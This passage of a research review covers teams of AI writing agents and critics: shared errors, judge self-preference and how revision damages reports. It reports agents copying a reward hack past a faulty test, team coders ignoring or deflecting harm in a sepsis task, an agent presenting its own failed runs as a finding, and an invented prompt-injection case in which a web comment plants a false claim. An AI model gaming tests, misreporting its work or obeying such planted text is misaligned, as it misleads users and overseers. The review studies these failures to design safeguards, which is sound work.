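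κ is 0 when two models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, κ rose with accuracy. If that trend continues, upgrading both the writer and the critic will reduce total errors, but the critic will share a larger proportion of the writer's remaining errors.

The models in both studies are old. Results from 2026 also show a lot of overlap, though most come from narrow tasks or small models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. An orchestrator that lets critics vote on each objection could discard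 correct ones in the same way. Passing on every objection avoids this but also passes on every false alarm.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models when they estimated how strongly various factors affect an outcome. There were only 34 estimates, however, and on real data the correlation fell once the analysis removed the models' shared confusion between a factor's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other factors stay fixed.

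*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates copies of one model from different models. Small models made rough numerical estimates, and the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models. If n estimates all correlate at ρ with one another, their average is worth

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. Two answers from one model are therefore worth 1.05 independent answers, and two answers from different models are worth 1.26. Thirty answers from one model are worth only 1.10. Letting the agents debate improved on a single agent by just 2% to 8%. Unlike in the leaderboard data, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

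The formula for two critics needs the correlation between their misses, but these figures describe numerical errors or choices among wrong answers, so none of them can be used in it directly. They still make it unsafe to assume that the correlation is zero.

### Models that judge work like their own

A critic can also approve a bad draft because it favours text that resembles its own, and this is hard to distinguish from the critic making the same mistake as the writer. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for marking other models. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. A critic that is less accurate than the writer may therefore object to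 correct claims.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions without giving them an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Goel and colleagues did not experimentally vary how similar the models were to the judges, so they can't show that similarity caused the higher marks.

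Résumé screening is an example of a task where the text matters more than a right answer. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* summarises an experiment in which models screening job applications showed a 67% to 82% bias towards résumés they had written themselves. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than other equally qualified applicants.

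An agent can also misread its own results. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks drawn from its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for other models so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A critic would probably need the experiment's settings to catch this.

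Hiding the writer's name may not help much. *The Quiet Bundling* reports a test in which Claude and OpenAI's Codex graded 25 pieces of code randomly labelled as the work of, for example, "Claude", "Codex" or "a human programmer". Neither gave meaningfully higher grades to code labelled as its own company's. Self-preference may therefore come from the text itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists several explanations: a model's own output may be better, more familiar to it, or written in a style it treats as good. Earlier studies still found some bias after controlling for quality. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reports an early experiment in which GPT-4 was much better than two weaker models at recognising its own summaries, but a link between recognition and preference doesn't show that one causes the other. If familiarity or style is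 responsible, a critic that runs on a different model should be less biased than a critic that runs on the same model but doesn't know who wrote the draft.

### Mixing models in one team

In *MAMM-Refine*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether two different models correct summaries better than two copies of one model. They divided the work into detecting unfaithful sentences, criticising them and rewriting the summary. Each agent first gave its own answer. The agents then read each other's answers and could change their own, for up to ten rounds.

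The table shows how well the agents detected unfaithful sentences in summaries of interviews (MediaSum) and council meetings (MeetingBank). Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful sentences an agent passes and the share of unfaithful ones it flags, so guessing scores 50%.

| Agents | MediaSum | MeetingBank |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o | 72.1% | 76.5% |
| One Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.7% | 77.7% |
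| Two GPT-4o | 72.5% | 75.5% |
| Two Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.5% | 76.1% |
| One of each | 74.3% | 80.2% |

Adding a second copy of the same model gave essentially no improvement. The mixed pair beat the better single agent by 1.6 and 2.5 points, but each test had only about 325 sentences, so gains this small could be due to chance.

Mixing models helped less with criticism. Two copies of one model found the right fault slightly more often than the mixed pair, which came second in both tests. The form of the task mattered more than the mix. Agents that picked the best critique or rewrite from several candidates did better than a single agent, but agents that read one another's versions and then wrote new ones did not. The full procedure, using the best arrangement for each step, also made summaries and long answers more faithful according to automatic measures, though one of those measures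 relied on GPT-4, which is related to one of the models in the team.

Later systems mix stronger models, but the gain from mixing remains uncertain. Skepthical's mix of models found about as many planted errors as GPT-5.5 alone with a checklist. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) ran a research agent on GPT-6.1 Sol, while GPT-6 Astra critiqued its plans and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed its draft papers. Over five studies, the critic raised 119 points about the agent's candidate questions, and the agent adopted 89 at least in part. The critic never changed which question the agent chose, but in each study it changed how the agent measured or compared something.

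The reviewer re-ran each study from its saved records and reproduced the numbers. It objected mainly to the interpretation. In one study, control tests with scrambled data had produced changes as large as those from the real data, but the abstract still presented the change in the real data as a result. After the review, the paper stated that the study had not established the effect.

The research agent fully or partly adopted all 40 of the reviewer's findings. That doesn't prove they were all correct, because an agent can give in to a mistaken objection. The reviewer differed from the research agent in its model, instructions and context. Fujimura did not run the research agent's own model as a reviewer on the same drafts, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

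### When nobody checks the whole

Adding checkers can also reduce checking, because each may leave a problem to the others, an effect social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

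In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to give up. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases their program caught.

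Teams gave up more safety than single agents. The gap was 59 points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team of the same agents will do on another.

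The records of the sepsis runs suggest a reason. With Mythos Preview, the teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed sick patients and, when they did discover this, to try to fix it. Some coders ignored the harm, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. The next table compares several changes with the original team across all five models. The last column shows how much of each gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

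| Change to the team | Gain in safety score (points) | Gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A single agent instead | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| One coder responsible for overall safety | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| A written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Responsible coder and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The responsible coder could change any coder's files and had to make sure that the finished program was safe. Giving one coder this responsibility seems to have helped mainly by restoring the missing tests and repairs, while the specification made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Only the two measures together reliably brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. In the recommender task, they brought the teams within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

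Ordinary review did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, even telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not help enough, but giving one named coder that responsibility usually did.

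The explanation is less certain than the gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw how each run turned out before labelling the agents' behaviour, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. In the recommender task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviour consistently accounted for part of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents were weighing conflicting goals rather than looking for factual errors.

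A report with one critic per section could have the same weakness, so someone still has to be responsible for the whole report. In the Merrowby case, the critics of the sleep and marks sections might both notice that the two sections apply different standards of evidence, and each might leave the other to resolve the conflict.

### How an accepted cheat spreads

Agents also learn from one another what a team will accept. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that exploit a flaw in the grading to pass. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code tailored to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered each design in advance. About four fifths of the agents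 used GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Even in the first round, before the record had any entries, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests.

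In one experiment, cheating spread between agents even though an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Agents also copied the same cheat more often when the record labelled it as accepted. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a later notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

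Warnings worked best before the system had accepted anything. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no verdict in the record, and 82% did when it was labelled "accepted". In another test without these labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Yet all 3,055 agents in these networks followed the rule on their next problem.

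Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. In a writing team, the closest equivalent would be an unsupported claim that a checker has approved and other writers can see. Nobody has tested whether those writers would then lower their own standards, but Vaid's result is a reason to label work "accepted" only after it has passed a real check.

### Which differences have evidence behind them

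The evidence is strongest for giving a critic sources or tools that the writer did not use. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, the verifiers were missing a disclosure they needed, which a different model could not have supplied. In a test on astrophysics papers, a Claude model caught more wrong numbers when it could run code than when it could not.

One of Fujimura's studies shows how easily two checks can end up relying on the same source. The research agent planned to use the same map to tune and test a method for tracking Swiss crops. The critic objected that errors in the map would affect both steps, so the agent switched to farmers' declarations. The reviewer then found that the true values and the labels for checking them came from the same database of declarations.

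Even a change of notation can make two attempts slightly less likely to share an error. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models turned programming tasks into formal specifications. When two attempts in the same formal language were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way in 25.2% of cases on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. With two different languages, the figures were 21.9% and 5.7%. Repeated checks by one automatic verifier give less independent evidence than their number suggests. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports that a verifier's errors on eight answers to the same question correlated at 0.53, which made the eight checks equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was strongest for answers with a complicated form, such as fractions and intervals, and close to zero where only the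 formatting differed.

Responsibility has strong experimental support from Srinivasan and colleagues, though only for Claude models and mainly on one task. The evidence for using a different model is reasonable but modest. Different models clearly share fewer errors than copies of one model, but in the only direct comparison here on faulty text, Wan and colleagues found a gain of about two points with models from 2024.

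A fresh context has the weakest support as a way of finding more factual errors. Song's effects were small and mostly uncertain. Cognition reports no comparison for its reviewer without shared context, and Waites reports none for separated roles. A fresh context may do more to stop bad habits. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

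## Does the draft improve after criticism?

Criticism improves a draft only if the critic names a real error, the writer corrects it and nothing else gets worse. Tests with planted errors measure only how often critics name them. In the Merrowby case, a critic might correctly say that 42 minutes should be 24. The writer could then fix the number, delete the sentence, or fix the number but drop the citation while rewriting the paragraph.

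A model that knows where an error is may still fail to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) therefore treats detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), models retried test questions after learning that their answers were wrong. They corrected only about 17% to 37% of these answers, while random guessing would have corrected 33%.

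Revision can also make correct answers wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models reconsider their answers to questions on reading, arithmetic and causation, without any new evidence. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test. Llama-3.1-8B made a large overall gain in arithmetic by correcting 381 answers, but it also changed 44 correct answers to wrong ones, nearly a fifth of those it had got right the first time.

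### What reports lose in revision

Revising a report can damage any of its hundreds of claims. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, measured this damage in five research agents, including products from OpenAI and Perplexity. They used research questions for which experts had listed the points a good report should cover. After each agent's first report, a model picked a missing point and asked for it as a user might. Another model then judged whether the revised report covered that point and still covered the points the first report had covered.

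The agents carried out more than 90% of these requests. But they dropped or weakened an average of 31% of the points they had already covered, and total coverage fell for every agent except DR Tulu. Even when a request concerned only the format, such as adding a summary, they damaged 21% of the points. When Perplexity's agent was told only to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the new versions had no citations.

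Further rounds of revision undid earlier repairs. By its fourth version, Perplexity's agent satisfied only 66% of the requests it had received. Agents covered more requests and did less damage when one message contained several of them, so a critic should send its objections together.

Chen and colleagues also tried two remedies. Turning the request into a detailed edit plan cut the share of covered points that the OpenAI agent damaged from 29.6% to 16.1%, and giving the revision to a separate agent cut it to 10.7%. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell further with both remedies, by 26 percentage points with the plan and 30 with the separate agent, compared with 22 without a remedy. The OpenAI agent ran on o4-mini, which is now old. The stronger o3 damaged 19.1% of its covered points, but it was tested on only ten questions.

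*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with broader criticism. The feedback described two or three gaps in the research, such as a neglected subtopic or a missing type of source, and left the agent to find the evidence. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 50 tasks. For comparison, the agents also revised their first reports without guidance.

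| Model | First report | Revised without guidance | First guided revision | Second guided revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

The first guided revision improved every model's reports, but the second made GPT-4.1's worse. After the second, GPT-4.1's reports no longer met 24% of the criteria they had met before, while DeepSeek's lost 9% and kept improving overall. All three models ran in LangChain's research system, which repeats the search and rewrites the whole report each time. Chen and colleagues had tested the same system, also mainly with GPT-4.1-mini, and its coverage fell when users asked for one missing point. The two studies used different questions, but their results suggest that a full rewrite helps only when there is a lot to add.

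The gains from guided feedback are probably larger than an ordinary critic could achieve by working out for itself what is missing, because Sabharwal and colleagues derived the feedback from the same criteria they used to score the reports.

Damage also builds up when nobody criticises the text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. After two edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had preserved 94% to 97% of the content, but after 20, only 72% to 81%. Basic tools for reading and writing files and running code did not help the four models tested with them. These edits transform whole documents, so correcting one sentence should do less harm, provided the agent changes only that sentence.

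### A manager that can send work back

Many agent frameworks have a manager agent that can reject work and order a revision. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), a study at Leiden University, tested whether this power improves reports. Two teams each wrote a business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, 86 reports in all, using product listings and customer reviews. Both teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen-3.5-122B, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 filled these roles. Their assignment to roles was random for each laptop and the same in both teams.

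In the first team, the manager could order up to two revisions of any agent's work. In the second, the manager could only comment, and the run ended after the critic's review, so the writer produced a single draft. The first manager also read the team's whole shared record, while the second read only the latest output, so the teams differed slightly in more than the manager's authority.

The same five models then scored each report from 1 to 5 for utility (recommendations, root causes and strategic depth) and clarity (structure, coherence and concision).

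| Average per report | No forced revision | Forced revision possible |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Clarity | 4.45 | 4.36 |
| Words | 1,036 | 1,046 |
| Hedging words per 1,000 words | 3.30 | 5.03 |
| Tokens used by the team | 49,370 | 74,781 |

Reports without forced revision scored higher on utility (d = 0.42, p = 0.009) and clarity (d = 0.34, p = 0.030), where d is the average difference between the two reports on each laptop, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Both differences are statistically significant but only about a tenth of a point. Forced revision used 51.5% more tokens and produced reports with 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". It had little room to improve the accuracy of the laptops' specifications, since 85 of the 86 reports gave them without error.

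Comparing successive drafts shows that the hedging came from revision. In the team with the powerful manager, the writer's first drafts did not differ from the other team's reports in hedging, length or variety of vocabulary. In the 31 runs where the writer revised, the second draft had 1.95 more hedging words per 1,000 and was 38 words longer, though the laptop, models and roles were the same for both drafts. A typical revision kept 88% of the previous draft's wording, so the writer mostly softened and added to its text rather than rethinking the analysis.

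Clarity was also 0.14 points lower for each time the manager sent work back. This evidence is weaker because the manager chose what to send back and may have chosen worse work more often. Excluding three runs in which the manager asked for a third revision halves this difference.

The experiment can't show that the hedging was a mistake, because "may" is sometimes the right correction to a claim that was too strong, and nobody measured whether the reports' analytical claims were true. The judges also agreed poorly on absolute scores. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.22 to 0.30 on utility and 0.08 to 0.17 on clarity. Still, all five favoured the reports without forced revision on utility, and four favoured them on clarity. Two people also compared 20 pairs of reports, without a clear result. One preferred the unrevised report in 14 of 20 pairs and the other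 in only 7 of 19.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that a failed check or a missing section should trigger revision, but a manager's general judgement of quality should not. They did not test this rule.

### Recomputing a number at every edit

In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested an automatic trigger of this kind for numbers. They first measured how three reviewers (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) respond to wrong numbers, using 60 recent papers. When they altered five numbers in a paper, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the average score fell by just 1.6 to 3.3 points out of 100, depending on the reviewer. Two reviews of the same unaltered paper differed by 2.0 to 4.8 points.

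A review can quote a wrong number in its summary without flagging the error, so the nine in ten is not a detection rate. Given the scores, a system that keeps whichever version scores higher may keep one with several wrong numbers.

PaperAnchor, the tool that Nguyen and Bagci built, does not rely on the score. For every number it adds or changes, the writer also supplies a recipe, a few lines of Python that compute the value from the raw data. Ordinary code then reruns the recipe and accepts the number if

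|r − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

where r is the recipe's unrounded result, v the printed number and d its number of decimal places. Suppose Merrowby had published its sleep diaries and the average gain was 23.8 minutes. A printed 24 differs from the result by 0.2, less than the permitted 0.5, so it passes. A printed 42 fails, and the writer receives the value 23.8 along with the error message.

Two more rules make the check harder to cheat. The recipe must read data files that have not changed since the session began, so the writer can't create a file containing the number it needs. The recipe must also not contain the printed number or do its own rounding.

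The main experiment tested where such a check should run. Sonnet 5.5 revised 24 drafts in response to a review. The drafts contained 138 planted errors, most of which made the paper's own method look better. In the table, a turn is one step of the writer's work.

| Placement of the check | Planted errors left per paper | Writer's turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Offered to the writer as a tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
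| Random refusal of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit of the finished paper by Opus 5.5, then repairs | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of edits with failing numbers | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in automatically from recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

Giving this writer the option to run the check had essentially no effect, but running it automatically removed every planted error. Sending the writer a message was enough, and refusing the edit took more turns without removing more errors. Random refusals left most of the errors in place, so the benefit came from the check rather than from making the writer try again.

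The automatic message also worked for Haiku and Opus. When the check was only a tool they could choose to use, Haiku left about one error in seven uncorrected and Opus left none. Nguyen and Bagci didn't test these two writers without the check, so it is unclear how much access to the tool helped them. In another test, they told Sonnet that the paper's headline results must not become less favourable, but it still corrected all 96 flattering errors when it received the automatic messages.

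Checking a number against its recipe doesn't show whether the recipe computes what the sentence describes. A recipe for the Merrowby figure might average all seven nights when the sentence is about school nights. If both averages round to 24, the number passes, but if they differ, the printed number can match the recipe and still be wrong. In a sample of numbers that writers had added themselves, people found 16 errors, of which the recipes exposed 14. In the other two cases, the recipe computed a slightly different quantity from the one in the text. One recipe, for example, counted 14 data series when the sentence meant 12, because two were variants of others.

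The planted errors were also an easy test, because every altered number already had a working recipe. Most claims in a report from web sources have no raw data from which to recompute them, and a recipe can't detect overreach or the omission of the pupils' marks. The closest equivalent for such claims is a check that reopens the cited passage whenever the writer changes the sentence, but a model or a person would still have to judge whether the passage supports it.

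### When the scores rise

Several studies report that papers improve after an AI reviewer comments on them. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), a research agent revised papers over five rounds, and they improved much more when it received a reviewer's comments than when it received a fixed instruction to improve its work. The average score from a separate reviewing system rose from 5.50 to 6.15. *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026) reports that three model judges rated papers higher after one round of review.

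These gains could be real, especially if criticism leads to new evidence. The agent in *AppliedScientist* could run experiments and search the literature in response to an objection, whereas a writer without new material can only reword its claims. But the higher scores don't show that the papers contain fewer errors. The rise from 5.50 to 6.15 uses each paper's best revision, and picking the best of several versions can produce some gain by chance. In one of Nguyen and Bagci's tests, a writer's score rose by about 6 points over four rounds in which the system kept the best of three candidates, but fresh reviews of the first and last drafts found no reliable gain.

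A draft's scores can also rise while its prose gets worse. *Agon* (2026) describes drafts that AI reviewers rated highly but that no longer read like human scientific writing. One opened with "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted". The system now has separate auditors for this problem, and the writer must fix what they find before the next ordinary review.

### When to revise and when to stop

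Whether to revise depends on how good the draft already is. Let p be the share of its claims that are sound, c the share of faulty claims that a round of criticism and revision corrects, and g the share of sound claims that the round spoils. Then

change in the share of sound claims = (1 − p)c − pg

The round therefore helps only if

c ÷ g > p ÷ (1 − p)

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the condition that an extra model call improves a draft only if it corrects more claims than it spoils. If 75% of the claims are sound, the share of unsound claims it corrects must be more than 3 times the share of sound claims it spoils. If 95% are sound, it must be more than 19 times as high.

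The critic in the earlier example of false alarms detects 60% of the wrong claims and flags 5% of the sound ones. Suppose the writer corrects 80% of the errors the critic flags, spoils 20% of the flagged sound claims, and spoils 2% of the other sound claims while rewriting. Then c is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, and g is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.029. The table applies these invented rates to two drafts with 200 claims each.

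| Draft | Wrong before | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 10.7 |
| Poor | 60 | 28.8 | 4.1 | 35.3 |

The same critic and writer greatly improve the poor draft and slightly damage the good one. At the same rates, further rounds would cut the poor draft's wrong claims from 35.3 to 23.1, then 17.1, then 14.2. The number would never fall below about 11.4, where each round spoils as many claims as it corrects. In practice, the gains would probably shrink faster, because the errors that survive one round are often ones the critic tends to miss.

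Smaller edits lower this limit. If the writer changed only the flagged sentences and spoiled just 0.1% of the others, the limit would fall to about 4.5, and the good draft would improve from 10 wrong claims to 7.3. False alarms would then cause most of the remaining damage, so a more accurate critic would also help.

The same reasoning applies to a single objection. If it is correct with probability q, the writer should act on it when

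0.8q > 0.2(1 − q) + m

where m is the number of other claims the edit is likely to spoil. In the good draft, only 39% of the critic's flags are correct, so m must stay below about 0.19. Rewriting a paragraph with ten other sound claims would spoil 0.2 on average, which is just too many. Changing only the sentence in question would be worthwhile. If someone first confirms the objection against the source, q rises to nearly 1 and even the larger edit makes sense.

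This calculation treats all errors as equal, but introducing a wrong figure into the summary might matter more than correcting the spelling of a name. Zhang's more general version weights new errors separately and subtracts the cost of the extra call.

A rule for choosing what to revise also needs testing. Zhang trained programs to predict from a first answer whether the model should reconsider it. With Qwen2.5-7B on a reading test, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model always revised and 86.0% when it revised selectively. But with Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the selective rule produced no gain. Designers can estimate how often their own system corrects errors and damages sound claims by planting errors in finished reports, running one round of criticism and revision, and counting both outcomes.

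For a report, the evidence supports revising when a critic can point to a failed check, a source passage that contradicts the draft, or a missing item that the user asked for. A general complaint that the argument could be stronger should not trigger a rewrite unless the writer can get new evidence. The writer should receive all the confirmed objections at once and change only the text they affect. The system can then recheck every changed claim and citation, and stop when no confirmed objection remains or when another round would probably introduce as many errors as it corrects. A fixed limit on rounds is useful because the writer may repeatedly fail to correct the same fault. If an objection remains when the limit is reached, a person should see it.

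The system also has to decide whether to keep each revision. *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026) describes a program that keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if the new version's overall score is higher, or if the score is the same but the quality targeted by the revision has improved and no other has declined. This rule rejects revisions that lower the score, but a wrong number may barely affect it. Comparing the two versions directly works better. In a pilot by Nguyen and Bagci, models shown a clean paper beside a copy with five wrong numbers chose the clean one in 88% to 94% of pairs.

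## What each agent may read, do and pass on

Critics and revisions deal with honest mistakes, but a team also needs rules about what each agent may read, change and trigger, and how much one agent should trust another. Anyone can put text on the web that is meant to steer the agents that read it, and an agent with too much access can do harm even if every page it reads is harmless.

### Four terms from computer security

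A trust boundary is a point where a system must check content or requests because the sender deserves less trust than the receiver. The most obvious one in a writing team is between the web and the researcher. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research on agent security by five boundaries.

| Boundary | What the system must keep apart | Example in a writing team |
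|---|---|---|
| User and agent | The user's material and the developer's instructions | A user uploads a document for the report |
| Agent and tool | What a tool returns and what the agent does next | A search returns a page that contains commands |
| Agent and execution | A decision and its effect in the world | An agent decides to submit a web form |
| Agent and agent | A message and an order | A research note reaches the writer |
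| System and environment | The whole team and the content and systems outside it | The team publishes to a website |

Jing and colleagues classify an attack by the boundary where separation first fails, because the damage may appear elsewhere. For example, a false sentence in a finished report may have entered through a search result several hand-offs earlier.

In prompt injection, a model mistakes text in a document or web page for an instruction. This can happen because the model's instructions and the pages it reads are text in the same context window. A good model usually tells them apart, but nothing about the context window guarantees that it will.

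Least privilege means giving each agent only the access its task needs. It limits what a model can do after a page has fooled it, but doesn't stop the page from fooling it. The fullest official advice on applying least privilege to agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies warn against excess access, such as a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also want the system to check permissions at every request, since a permission that was appropriate when the system started may not be an hour later.

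A confused deputy is a trusted component that a less trusted one leads into misusing its authority. In the agencies' example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its usual job, so nobody notices for some time.

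In a writing team, the orchestrator is the agent most likely to become a "confused deputy", one that is tricked into misusing its permissions. Even if the researcher cannot publish, an orchestrator that can publish and acts on whatever the research notes suggest may let the author of a web page the researcher read publish through it.

### How a stranger's comment becomes a finding

Suppose, in the same invented case, that the Merrowby page lets residents leave comments. One commenter asks AI systems to report that education officials have confirmed the trial's results, though none have.

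The researcher reads the whole page, including the comments. It may not follow the request but still accept the claimed confirmation as fact. It then writes this note: "Merrowby 2024, later start: +24 min sleep, results confirmed by education officials [M1]."

Anyone looking at the page could see that the confirmation came from a resident and was part of a message to machines. The note leaves out both facts. It is less dangerous than the page in one way, because it omits the command that later agents might have obeyed, but it makes the false claim more convincing. It cites the town's own web address, puts the comment in the same clipped style as the genuine finding beside it, and reaches the writer from another member of the team.

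The writer now produces "Education officials have confirmed that pupils slept longer", with a citation. A critic that has only the draft and the note will find that they match. A critic that opens the page may still pass the sentence because the words appear there, so it has to check who on the page is making the claim. Opening the page also puts the comment into the critic's context window, where it could affect the verdict.

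The same thing can happen without an attacker, as with the invented Space Force commitment that Hirsch and colleagues traced. Jing and colleagues point out that agents forward and summarise one another's messages and store them in shared memory, so a fault in one agent can spread through the whole system. They cite a 2024 demonstration in which one compromised agent passed malicious instructions to others through their normal collaboration.

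### What security bodies ask for

On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA released joint guidance from six agencies on AI agents (CISA, 2026). It does not discuss report writing, but several of its recommendations fit a writing team closely. The agencies want designers to give agents separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" (which acts on other systems), and to put strict controls on the hand-offs between them. No agent should be able to change its own privileges. If one agent delegates authority to another without prior approval, the delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

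The agencies also recommend that controls on agents follow the zero-trust guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. Under zero trust, a system doesn't accept a request merely because it comes from inside the organisation's network. For a writing team, this means that the other agents don't trust a note merely because it comes from the team's own researcher.

OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, lists the ten most critical security risks for agents in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP, 2025), which it developed with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. The agencies recommend OWASP's material on generative AI to organisations working out how someone might attack their system.

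This advice comes mostly from experience with other software. The agencies don't measure how much each practice helps, and they acknowledge that tests of agent security are still immature. There is especially little research on slow attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classified 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how quickly an attack takes effect. Some papers fitted more than one class, so there were 144 classifications. Only nine concerned the slowest attacks on coordination between agents, on outside suppliers of tools or on governance. Chu classified the papers alone, so a second reviewer might get a slightly different count.

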